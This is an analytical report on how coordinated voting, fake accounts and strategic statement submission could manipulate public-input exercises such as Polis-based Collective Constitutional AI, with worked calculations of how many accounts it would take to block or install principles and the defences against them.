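# Strategic manipulation and fake accounts in public-input voting on AI behaviour

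## Public input on AI behaviour and the ways to game it

In a public-input exercise on AI, a developer of AI models, or an organization working with one, asks members of the public how the models should behave and turns their answers into written guidance. The large developers already keep documents that such guidance can feed into. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a text it calls a constitution. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI issued a revised version on 29 October 2026 and invited public comments.

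Company staff write AI constitutions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, these documents, unlike legal constitutions, do not come from a democratic process that would signal the consent of the governed. Public-input exercises are attempts to add a little of that process, and anyone who can manipulate the vote in one gains some influence over how a widely used product behaves.

### How an exercise runs

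Organizers first recruit participants, often around a thousand people chosen to resemble a larger population. They then collect statements, which are short proposals such as "The AI should say so when it is unsure." The organizers usually write the first few, and participants add their own. Participants vote on one another's statements, typically by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. An aggregation rule turns the votes into a short list of selected or ranked statements, which the organizers give to the developer.

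Moderators screen the collected statements before participants vote on them. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024), moderators remove hateful or toxic statements. In large conversations they also remove near-duplicates, which waste participants' time and leave too few votes on each statement.

Developers differ widely in what they do with the list. The project behind *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used the public's principles directly in training, through a method in which a model receives feedback according to a written constitution. OpenAI was more cautious. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy and product plans, then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

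### The exercises since 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that develops ways for the public to steer technology, ran an early pilot with OpenAI in June 2023. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about making AI safe, after OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them. Meanwhile, OpenAI started a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI creates team to inform AI models with public input* reports that a permanent Collective Alignment team grew out of the programme in January 2024. Later in 2023, CIP and Anthropic used the consultation platform Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the result.

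Meta chose Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample studies a question, discusses it in small groups and answers a survey before and after. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page lists 1,545 participants for Meta's Community Forum on Generative AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarizes a similar forum, which six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined in November 2025 with 503 participants from India and the United States. Participants discuss options that the organizers have fixed beforehand, so an outsider cannot add a proposal.

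In OpenAI's August 2025 exercise, participants also did not vote on statements written by the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and gave their reasons. A researcher or a reasoning model then used the rankings and reasons to infer which changes to the Model Spec would match participants' preferences. In *CoVal*, published in January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released another dataset, built mainly from the same study. It contains criteria for a good answer that participants had rated or written.

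Other recent consultations asked for opinions but did not put rules for models to a vote. Anthropic interviewed tens of thousands of its users in December 2025 for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for the company in November and December 2025, and The Decoder covered the poll in *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. California's consultation was the most open. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) invites every resident to comment on a state platform, but about AI and jobs rather than how models behave.

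So far, people have had little to gain from manipulating public input on AI behaviour. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), developers have clearly explored democratic governance of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. That may be one reason why there are no recorded attacks on the AI exercises and most of the evidence on manipulation comes from other systems.

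The incentive to manipulate public input could grow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a randomly selected council of 100 citizens choose three model constitutions, and that developers who want federal contracts adopt one of them. Members of the public could submit a constitution to the council by gathering 100,000 electronic signatures. An organization able to forge that many signatures would get its constitution considered, although the council could still reject it.

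### Four families of rule

Polis sorts participants who voted alike into opinion groups. It then ranks statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chance of agreement in each group. A statement that one group rejects therefore scores low, however much the others like it.

A bridging score is high only when people who usually disagree with each other support the same item. The best-known example is Community Notes, where users of the social network X write notes that correct posts or add context, and rate each other's notes. Software places every rater on a scale inferred from past ratings, and a note needs support from different parts of that scale. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, treat Polis and Community Notes as related methods because both start from a table of participants and statements and count a statement as representative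 when otherwise dissimilar people endorse it.

Quadratic voting gives each participant a fixed budget of credits to spread over the statements. One vote on a statement uses 1 credit, two votes use 4 and ten use 100. Participants can therefore show that they care strongly about a statement, but doing so leaves them far fewer credits for the others.

A proportional slate is a set of statements in which each like-minded group gets places in proportion to its size. If the slate has ten places, a group with a fifth of the participants gets two. The group doesn't need anyone else's agreement, which a bridging score would require.

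### Three ways to attack, two things to gain

The simplest attack is coordinated voting, in which a bloc of accounts follows a common plan and concentrates its votes where they will most affect the result. Members of the bloc may also vote strategically, meaning they vote against their real opinions when doing so serves them better.

Fake accounts, which computer scientists call sybils, are multiple accounts that one person or organization controls. They make coordination easy because the attacker has nobody to persuade. Using them is easier in an open consultation, where the attacker only has to register the accounts, than in an exercise with a recruited sample, where the accounts must first get into the pool the organizers draw from.

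The remaining attack uses strategic statements, which people word, time or duplicate to exploit the aggregation rule. CoVal's scoring method leaves a lot of room for this. A criterion's weight in the full CoVal score is its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else saw them, so each had only its writer's rating. A participant who gave their own criterion a 10 thus gave it a weight of 10, the same as a criterion that sixteen people rated at 5 on average, because the fourth root of sixteen is two. This did no harm, because Hitzig and colleagues recruited their participants, screened out unusable criteria and offer the score as a diagnostic tool. If the same score decided which rules a model must follow, participants would gain far more influence by writing criteria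 than by rating them.

An attacker can use any of these methods either to get an unpopular statement selected (installing) or to keep a popular one out (blocking). Protecting against installing often makes blocking easier. If every opinion group must agree, an unpopular statement has little chance of being selected, but an attacker who captures one group can block any statement. Proportional slates give groups less power to veto statements, but they let any bloc large enough to earn a place choose the statement that fills it.

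*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the public keep revising a model's constitution and that each provision be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A bloc too small to delete a provision might still get it marked as contested, depending on how the organizers measure disagreement.

### Organizing and manipulation

An aggregation rule that uses only the votes cannot reliably distinguish fake accounts from a real minority that turns out and votes sincerely. Suppose a patients' association writes to its members about an open consultation, and fifty of them vote for what they believe. If a lobbying firm instead registered fifty accounts and had them cast the same votes, the rule would have to treat the two cases alike, even though the patients' participation is not an attack. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as who holds the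 accounts or how they came to join.

Checking identities is not a complete solution either, because real people with a right to take part can still vote strategically. The association might tell its members to vote against a statement they like to improve another statement's chances.

Whether fifty extra patients are a problem depends on what the exercise is for. If the organizers want to estimate what the public thinks, the extra patients distort the estimate even though each of them is honest, and the remedy is to select a sample instead of relying on volunteers. If the exercise works more like an election, the patients have influenced the result legitimately by turning out. Organizers confuse these two purposes when they let anyone take part and then present the result as the view of the public.

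### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that, under broad conditions, no acceptable voting rule can ensure that nobody ever gains by voting insincerely. If a rule involves no chance and can produce at least three different outcomes, and voters may have any preferences among them, then either one voter decides everything or there is some situation in which a voter does better by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version covers all forms of ballot, including votes to agree or disagree.

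The outcome here is the finished list of statements, and even a handful of statements can produce many different lists. If a list has one place left and two statements compete for it on their share of agreement, a participant who likes both can improve their favourite's chances by voting against the other. No refinement of the four families will remove every opportunity of this sort.

The theorem shows only that opportunities for manipulation exist, however. It doesn't show how often they arise, how much a voter would need to know about everybody else's votes to use them, or how much damage would follow. Two voting rules can both be open to manipulation even if one takes only a few accounts to manipulate and the other takes hundreds.

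Some cases fall outside its conditions. If organizers adopt every statement that a majority supports, with no limit on the number, and each participant judges each statement independently of the others, then voting honestly is always the best strategy. Voting dishonestly can help a participant when only a limited number of statements can be adopted, or when votes on one statement affect how much a person's vote on another counts.

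The theorem also concerns a fixed set of voters choosing among fixed options, so it does not cover people who add voters or write new options. In a majority vote on a single statement, nobody has a reason to lie, but anyone who can create enough accounts will win. There are separate impossibility results for fake accounts.

### A common example

Suppose the votes of 1,000 honest participants divide them into two opinion groups, one of 600 and one of 400. A bloc of 50 accounts, which may or may not belong to real people, then joins and makes up a little under 5% of the new total. For simplicity, everyone votes on every statement and nobody passes.

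Statement P has the support of 90% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller one, and the bloc wants to block it. Statement Q has the support of 5% of each group, and the bloc wants it adopted. The baseline is a plain count of votes, with no grouping or weighting.

| Statement | Honest agreement | Agreement with the bloc's votes | Bloc needed to reverse a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (to block) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 880 of 1,050 (83.8%) | just over 760 accounts |
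| Q (to install) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 100 of 1,050 (9.5%) | just over 900 accounts |

Under a simple majority, the fifty accounts are far too few to change the outcome for P or Q. If the organizers keep only statements with at least 85% agreement, the accounts push P off the list but still can't change the outcome for Q.

Assuming that everyone votes on every statement understates the influence of a disciplined bloc. In a large consultation, each participant may see only part of the list, while the bloc can vote on all of it. If only 100 honest participants, with the same spread of opinion, have voted on each statement, the fifty accounts lower P to about 59% and raise Q to about 37%. With that turnout, just over 90 accounts would give Q a majority.

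## Coordinated voting in Polis: the Collective Constitutional AI case

Anthropic and CIP published the rules and anonymized votes from their 2023 Polis exercise, so anyone can calculate how many accounts it would have taken to change the outcome.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to reflect the population's age, gender, income and geography. Two screening questions asked what people had recently read about and what they had discussed with friends or family. Only those who chose generative AI both times could take part. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, pilots without this screening drew more spam.

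Participants used a modified version of Polis inside a web app. The organizers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all available statements if there were fewer than 30, before adding their own. This requirement reduced duplicate and nonsensical statements.

The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper gives an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The moderators removed duplicates and anything hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand, and they rewrote statements where they could. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." They also removed demands that a written principle could not meet, such as that the AI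 should report illegal activity.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the organizers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC). Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The organizers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and kept statements from the top of the ranking down until the public's list also contained 95 ideas, which gave an effective cutoff of 0.723.

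Working by hand, two people independently split the statements into ideas, three merged those that overlapped, and they settled disagreements by consensus. For example, they merged three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination into one. Merging kept an idea from gaining weight in training merely because many people had submitted it, and it also removes the benefit of flooding the list with copies. The final constitution had 75 principles, reworded as instructions that begin "Choose the response that".

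"AI should be an ordained minister" failed because few people agreed with it. Two other statements failed because the groups disagreed about them. One put the collective good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

A single principle may have visibly changed the model's behaviour. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When the organizers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while a comparison model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. One exchange cannot prove that the principle caused the refusal, but it suggests that somebody could influence a model's responses by getting a principle adopted.

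### How Polis forms opinion groups

Polis has to tell participants apart before it can count their votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe two ways to do this: participants log in through a social media account, or the organizer's website passes on their identities. If an organizer requires neither, a website usually recognizes a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so someone who changes device or deletes the cookie looks like a new person. *What we think about Polis*, by @agoracitizen.network, warns that one person can create multiple identities by using several devices or VPNs, which hide an internet connection's origin. The group behind the post has an interest in pointing out this weakness because it is building a system with stronger identity checks, but the weakness exists wherever nothing else ties an account to a person.

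The software then puts the votes into a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. If a participant has not seen a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average of the votes others cast on it. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, because that is too little information to place them.

A matrix with hundreds of columns is hard to divide into groups, so Polis uses principal components analysis to reduce it to a flat map. The map's two axes are the directions along which participants' votes vary most, and people who vote alike end up close together. Those who have voted on few statements end up near the centre, because averages fill most of their row. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements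 and Cₚ is the number that participant has voted on.

Polis then applies k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, k, so that the points lie as close as possible to the centres of their groups. It tries every k from two to five and picks the division with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer participants are to their own group than to the others. While a conversation is still running, however, Polis adopts a new number of groups only after that number has come out best at least four times in a row. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find groups and that k-means can detect only a limited range of patterns.

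Finally, Polis calculates each statement's GAC, the product of the groups' estimated chances of agreement:

GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₖ(s), where P_g(s) = (1 + A_g) / (2 + N_g)

Here A_g is the number of people in group g who agreed with statement s, and N_g is the number in the group who voted on it in any way. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate by pulling it towards one half, strongly when there are few votes and hardly at all when there are hundreds.

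Passes count towards N_g but not A_g, so passing on a statement lowers the statement's score exactly as much as disagreeing with it. A bloc can therefore block a statement inconspicuously by passing, since "Pass / Unsure" looks like honest indecision and moves an account less on the map than disagreeing would.

### Blocking P

In the running example, 90% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller group agree with statement P. Its GAC is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or 0.762 with smoothing. Both scores are above the 2023 cutoff of 0.723.

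Suppose some of the bloc's accounts join the smaller group and disagree with P. If everyone votes on P and there is no smoothing, the score with b such accounts is 0.90 × 340/(400 + b). It drops below 0.723 once b reaches 24. With Polis's smoothed estimates, 22 accounts are enough.

In 2023, however, participants saw only a small part of the list. If all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each statement received about 139 on average. If those votes split in the same proportions as in the example, about 83 came from the larger group and 56 from the smaller one. Four accounts in the smaller group would then be enough to push P below the cutoff, or two with smoothing.

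| Aim, with a cutoff of 0.723 | Everyone votes, no smoothing | Everyone votes, smoothed | 139 votes, no smoothing | 139 votes, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block P from the smaller group | 24 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Block P from the larger group | 35 | 33 | 5 | 3 |
| Install Q, using both groups | about 5,300 | about 5,300 | about 740 | about 740 |

To get into the smaller group, the accounts have to vote as its members do on the statements that divide the two groups. But they don't all have to get in, because the fifty accounts can block P however they are split between the groups, even if all of them are in one. They also don't look unusual, because it is ordinary for 24 more people to disagree with a popular statement in a group of more than 400.

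Suppose a statement has score S, the cutoff is t, and n members of a group have voted on it. Ignoring smoothing, a bloc needs slightly more than n × (S/t − 1) accounts in that group to block the statement, so it needs fewer accounts in a smaller group. If Polis counted all 1,000 people together instead of multiplying across groups, with the same proportional gap between P and the cutoff, the bloc would need 59 accounts instead of 24. If the smaller group had 100 members, it would need six.

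Statement P is a fairly easy target because it starts near the cutoff. Blocking a statement with 95% agreement in both groups would take 100 accounts if everyone voted on it, or 14 if it received 139 votes. Still, the cutoff of 0.723 was only a little above the median score of 0.70, so modest changes could have moved statements from the middle of the ranking on or off the list.

### Installing Q

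Q has 5% support in each group, so its GAC is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Even if the bloc added enough supporters to the smaller group to bring agreement there close to 100%, Q's score would reach only about 0.05, because agreement in the larger group would still be 5%.

The bloc therefore has to overwhelm the honest voters in both groups. This takes at least 5,300 accounts or so, with about 2,900 in the larger group and 2,400 in the smaller one. A simple majority would take just over 900. With 139 honest votes on Q, that 5,300 drops to about 740, which is still hundreds of times as many accounts as it takes to block P. Under GAC, installing a statement that nearly everybody dislikes takes far more accounts than the few needed to remove one that most people like.

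In 2023, the organizers filled a list of 95 ideas rather than setting a cutoff in advance, and the list happened to end at 0.723. To keep P out, a bloc must therefore push it below the best statement that would otherwise have missed the list, which may take slightly more accounts than the table shows.

When P drops out, another idea takes its place. A statement that just missed the list can therefore get in without gaining a vote, if a bloc knocks out one of the ideas above it. The same accounts can also support the marginal statement while passing on its rivals. This makes it much easier to install a statement that already has decent support, but doesn't by itself help one as unpopular as Q.

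Opposing everything is useless for a bloc inside one of the honest groups. If everyone votes on every statement, it lowers all the scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. To help Q, the bloc would have to support Q and oppose its competitors for a place on the list. About 785 accounts could then lift Q onto the list if everyone voted and the accounts stayed spread across both honest groups. They probably wouldn't stay there, because accounts that reject nearly everything vote very much alike, and Polis would tend to put them in a group of their own.

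### A bloc with its own opinion group

The effect of such a group follows from the published method. Suppose Polis finds three groups: the 600, the 400 and the bloc of fifty. If all fifty disagree with P, the estimated agreement in their group is 1/52, or about 0.02, and P's score falls from 0.762 to 0.015. Even if none of the fifty votes on P, smoothing sets the group's agreement at one half, and P scores 0.381. Under a fixed cutoff of 0.723, fewer than 5% of the participants therefore have something close to a veto over the entire list.

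For this to happen, k-means with three groups must separate the bloc from everyone else, and the silhouette coefficient must be higher for that division than for one with two groups. In a live conversation, it must be higher four times in a row. The bloc improves its chances by voting identically on many statements and differently from both honest groups.

Ordinary participants make this easier by voting on only part of the list. Before correction, someone who has voted on a seventh of the statements is, on average, about a seventh as far from the centre as they would be if they had voted on all of them. The square-root correction raises that to about 38%. Bloc accounts that vote on everything keep their full distance, so they stand out more. Small and colleagues also reported a software bug that weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations, and said they would fix it.

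However, Polis usually reports just two groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found that 85 of 114 Polis conversations from around the world ended with two. In that case, the bloc gets its own group only if Polis merges the 600 and the 400 into the other.

That depends on distances, because k-means is designed to minimize the sum of squared distances between participants and the centres of their groups. Merging the two honest groups adds 240 times the squared distance between their centres to this sum. Merging the bloc of fifty with the group of 400 adds about 44 times the squared distance between those two centres. To stay separate, the bloc must be at least about 2.3 times as far from that group as the honest groups are from each other. This is hard in a polarized conversation but easier when honest participants mostly agree, as they did in 2023, because their groups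 are then close together.

The merger would be very damaging if the organizers filled their list by rank. The 1,000 honest participants now form one group, in which 5% support Q and 88% support P. If the fifty accounts support Q and oppose everything else, Q scores about 0.050 and P about 0.017. Every other statement scores at most 0.02, because the bloc's group rejects it almost unanimously. The fifty accounts can then choose what gets adopted as well as block statements. If the organizers instead required a fixed minimum score of 0.723, their list would be empty, which would at least make it obvious that something had gone wrong. If the honest participants remain in two groups, the same tactic takes about 280 accounts to lift Q above P.

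A bloc that votes this way is easy to spot because Polis shows which statements distinguish each group. Organizers would see a small group that rejects almost everything other people like. A more careful bloc could oppose only a few statements, but then it would vote much like everyone else and might not get its own group.

Gelauff explains that each update to the grouping starts from the result of the last one, so the groups also depend on earlier states of the conversation, not only on the final votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated groups are more accurate. But under GAC, the number of groups determines how many estimates are multiplied. A bloc that arrives early might also influence the grouping more than one that arrives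 late.

Gelauff recommends that organizers repeat the analysis after voting closes, with suspicious accounts removed. If removing twenty accounts adds P to the list or drops Q from it, the result was too fragile to rely on. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the study over concerns about the integrity of their votes.

### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

Mass mobilization is less of a worry once like-minded people form one opinion group. Recruiting more of them adds little, because the group still contributes only one number between 0 and 1 to each statement's GAC. Suppose 95% of Uber's supporters and 20% of its 600 opponents agree that Uber is better than a taxi. If the number of supporters grows from 500 to 5,000, the overall share of voters who agree rises from 54% to 87%, but the statement's GAC stays at 0.19.

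Taiwan held a consultation on Uber in the summer of 2015 through vTaiwan, a process that brings citizens and officials together to work on laws. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes the consultation as the first test of that process. The facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and paid for Facebook posts to reach a wider public. Shareable puts the turnout at 3,000, while Small and colleagues put it at close to 2,000, of whom 1,238 remained after Polis removed those with fewer than seven votes.

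In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng followed the consultation day by day, using groups that a data scientist from Polis had recomputed. There were four groups on 15 July, the first official day of voting, three the next day, and two the day after, when more of the participants seemed to favour regulating or suspending Uber. By 14 August the pro-Uber group had become the larger.

According to the sociologist Edward Walker, Uber used its app in New York the same summer to send riders to a petition against the mayor's proposed rules, and the mayor and City Council eventually received 17,000 emails opposing them. No one has established that Uber did anything similar in Taiwan. The pro-Uber group may have grown because of the facilitators' advertising, or because passengers heard about the consultation later than taxi drivers did.

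Whatever the cause, the larger pro-Uber group did not turn the consultation into a victory for Uber. Small and colleagues found broad agreement that drivers should carry liability insurance and that regulation should be fair, but statements praising Uber's drivers over taxi drivers remained divisive. These results fit the reply but are weak evidence for it, since there may have been no campaign to resist. Both camps were also large and distinct, so we can learn little from the case about a bloc of fifty accounts.

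Even in theory, the reply is only partly right. It covers only attempts to get divisive statements adopted, and it assumes that new recruits join their own side. If Uber's supporters had voted like taxi drivers on most statements, some of them might have been placed in the opposing group and changed its level of agreement. A very large influx could also alter the groups themselves. Because k-means minimizes the total distance over all participants, it may split a huge, varied group in two and attach a small minority to one of the halves. The minority's agreement would then no longer be counted separately. The reply also doesn't address blocking, which a bloc with its own group can do with very few members.

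Participants may be able to learn such tactics during voting, since organizers can choose to show them the map of opinion groups while it is under way. Moats and Tseng mention some indication that advanced users already know how to exploit the algorithm, and warn that a more detailed map could help people see the effects of their votes.

### What recruitment protected

Two to four accounts could have blocked a statement like P in 2023, but only if they had first got into the sample. If PureSpectrum had drawn its 1,002 participants at random from a pool of a million eligible people, an attacker would have needed about 4,000 accounts in the pool to expect four places in the sample. Recruitment would thus have multiplied the number of accounts needed by about a thousand. The fixed sample size also kept an attacker from adding accounts until the result changed.

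This protection depended on the quality of the panel. Commercial panels do not draw at random from a reliable list of people, and they also have problems with fraud. The organizers collected no names and relied on PureSpectrum's demographic data. The screening questions helped to keep out spam, but anyone who guessed the desired answers could have passed. Recruitment also could not prevent a few genuine participants from voting strategically, though they would have had to find one another first to coordinate.

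An open link offers none of this protection unless the organizer adds identity checks. If the first few accounts are not enough, an attacker can try again with another browser or device.

CIP has since made the 2023 method available through an open-source tool, described in *Community Models*, that lets any group write a constitution using Polis and GAC. A model checks its draft answers against the constitution and revises them before replying. CIP tried the tool with several communities, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison terms. Organizers who adopt the tool must decide for themselves whom to admit and how to check participants' identities.

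In a small, close community, people may know who is taking part, which can work better than a technical check. But small numbers also make the vote easier to manipulate. In a community of 100 with the same 60–40 division and the same support for P as in the common example, smoothing lowers P's score to 0.739. Under the 2023 cutoff, one extra account in the smaller group could block P.

So far there has been little reason to manipulate these votes. CIP reports that the communities finished their constitutions but made limited use of the resulting chatbots. It now thinks the method would be more useful for systems that affect a whole community, such as AI tutors in a school district, AI-assisted triage in a hospital or legal tools in a state court. Suppliers, staff and advocacy groups would care a great deal about the rules for such systems, and an open voting link would make it easy for them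 to vote through extra accounts.

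## Strategic statement submission in Polis

The calculations so far assumed a fixed list of statements with votes spread evenly over it. In a real Polis conversation, participants write many of the statements, and most participants see only some of them. An attacker who can influence which statements are on the list, or which participants see them, may need fewer accounts than one who only votes.

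### A study of 119 conversations

For the August 2026 study, Gelauff searched the web for Polis conversations whose organizers had published the votes, and found 271 after removing duplicates. Gelauff then excluded 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a clear start and end, six quarantined datasets and two over "vote-integrity concerns". The remaining 119 contain about 6.9 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and ran for 11 days.

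The paper doesn't explain what was wrong with the two conversations. We also can't estimate from these two cases how common manipulation is, because Gelauff was not looking for it and a careful attacker would have left nothing suspicious.

The sample is also limited to published conversations, and one Slovak organizer ran 22 of the 119. The published files rarely show when a moderator accepted a statement or which statements each participant saw, so Gelauff reconstructed both from the votes and the source code. The study is observational, so it can't establish what caused the patterns it found.

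In 48 conversations that Gelauff calls exhaustible, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in 64 open-ended conversations. The 2023 Anthropic exercise was open-ended, with about 38 votes per person on a list of 275 statements. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) gives a similar average of 18.2% for 18 Polis datasets. The order of the statements hardly matters when people vote on nearly all of them, but when they vote on a seventh of the list, the software's choice of what to show next determines how many votes each statement gets.

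### Burying a new statement

Polis shows one statement at a time, and participants can't choose the next one. The software draws it at random, giving each statement a chance in proportion to its priority. Small and colleagues published the formula in 2021, and Gelauff derives the same one from the source code:

p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)  and  a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

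A and P are the numbers of agrees and passes, and S is the number of votes of any kind. E is the statement's extremity, meaning its distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is large for statements that divide participants. The last factor boosts new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

Before anyone votes on a statement with an extremity of zero, p and a are both one half, so its priority is (½ × ½ × 9)², or about 5.1. If the first five voters all pass, its priority drops to (1/7 × 1/7 × 5)², or about 0.01. If they all agree, it rises to about 13.5, nearly 1,300 times what it would be if they all passed.

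A disagree vote harms a statement less than a pass does, because a pass both raises the pass rate *p* and lowers the agreement rate *a*. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, frequent passes suggest that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, although there is some discussion of whether people also pass on expert statements because of their technical language. Honest participants may therefore unintentionally cause a technical rule for an AI system to be shown less often, and a bloc that does this deliberately will look much like them.

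Suppose a conversation has 100 older statements, each with 100 votes, including 60 agrees and 10 passes, which gives each a priority of about 0.28. A new statement has a 15% chance of being shown next, but after five passes that chance falls to about 1 in 2,700. Someone who votes on 30 statements then has about a 1.3% chance of seeing it, compared with 30% for any given older statement.

The bloc can't choose which statements it sees, but because of the newness bonus, an account that clicks through 30 statements will almost certainly see the new one it is targeting. The bloc has to vote early, though. If five honest participants have already agreed with the statement, five passes only lower its priority to 0.56, which is still twice that of an older statement.

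Polis also gives authors some protection, probably by accident. It assumes that people support what they submit and automatically records an "agree" for them. If that vote counts in the formula like any other, burying a statement takes more accounts:

| Next votes on the statement | Priority without the author's agree | Priority with the author's agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Five agrees | 13.5 | 11.8 |
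| Five disagrees | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Five passes | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Ten passes | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

If the author's own agree vote is counted, five passes make a statement about a quarter as likely to be shown as an older one, and about ten hide it almost completely. Trying to promote a statement is much less effective. Five extra agree votes slightly lower its priority, because they reduce the bonus for new statements faster than they raise its rate of agreement.

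A buried statement can recover if participants agree with it. Without the author's vote, one agree vote raises its priority from 0.01 to 0.08, and a second raises it to 0.20. But on average, about 77 people have to take part before one of them sees the statement, which is nearly a quarter of the turnout in the median conversation, and the bloc can keep voting "pass" on it.

Losing those votes matters because smoothing lowers a popular statement's GAC when few people have voted on it. Statement P from the common example needs about 60 honest votes to reach the 2023 cutoff of 0.723, even if no bloc account votes on it. Organizers who later discover the bloc can delete its passes and recalculate, but they can't recover the votes that honest participants never had a chance to cast.

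Gelauff's evidence for these effects comes from the code, not from an observed attack. Early votes could not lower a statement's priority before January 2018, when every statement had the same priority, or from March 2025 to July 2026, when a bug made priorities equal again. Polis used the formula at the time of the 2023 exercise, but the exercise ran on a modified version of Polis. The bug has been fixed, so the formula applies again.

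### Submitting late

The bloc of fifty accounts was far too small to install the unpopular statement Q when 139 honest participants voted on it. But the bloc can wait to submit Q until the conversation is about to close, when few honest participants will have time to vote on it.

Suppose seven of them do, four from the larger group and three from the smaller, and all seven disagree. If 28 bloc accounts sit in the larger group and 22 in the smaller, and all fifty agree, Q's smoothed score is 29/34 × 23/27, or about 0.727. Q gets onto the list with no honest support. The bloc would first need to vote like members of each group, then submit Q at a quiet hour, since the newness bonus would otherwise quickly show it to many people. I inferred this attack from the published method and know of no case of it.

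The simplest defence is to stop taking statements before voting ends. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* gives the example of a two-week conversation that closes to new statements after one week, so that participants have time to vote on everything. Organizers could also ignore any statement with fewer votes than a bloc could plausibly supply. But an early deadline favours groups that were organized from the start, because people who join in the second week can vote on statements but not submit their own.

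### Copies of a statement

Participants in Polis conversations submit duplicate statements even when nobody is trying to cheat. Small and colleagues report that this becomes more likely as the list of statements grows. Judging from how Polis works, an attacker could use duplicates in several ways.

The most direct tactic is to fill places on the list with copies of popular statements. If P is tenth on a ten-place list, one accepted copy of a more popular statement pushes it off, even if the bloc casts no votes. Anthropic and CIP prevented this in 2023 by merging similar ideas by hand. Submitting copies of Q doesn't help it, because people who dislike a statement will usually dislike it in other words too.

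Weakening an idea by splitting its votes is harder in Polis than in an election where each voter picks one candidate, because a participant can agree with both versions of a statement. Copies do compete with other statements for attention, however. To push P below 60 votes in the 2023 exercise, an attacker would have needed about 370 extra statements, assuming that participants voted no more than they did. Gelauff found that conversations with 10% more statements had about 2% more votes per participant. If that held here, the attacker would have needed about 510 extra statements, and moderators would probably have noticed either number.

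Flooding can do more damage where software chooses a few arguments for each voter to read. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated such a platform and measured coverage, the share of reasons in circulation that reached voters. When attackers flooded the platform with submissions that all gave the same reason, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34. With weights adjusted for the number of authors, it fell only to 0.44. The voters were simulated and the platform wasn't Polis, so these figures don't apply directly to Polis. The adjustment also depends on knowing that different authors are different people, which an open Polis link doesn't ensure.

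Copies can also change the opinion groups. A batch of statements on one question adds variation in a single direction, which can become one of the two axes of Polis's map. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, the first axis accounted for 22% of the variation across 98 statements, about as much as 22 average statements, and the second for 6.2%, about as much as six. Seven versions of an unrelated question could therefore have replaced the second axis, and 22 could have replaced the first, if everybody had voted on all of them and answered consistently. It would take more versions if people saw only some of them.

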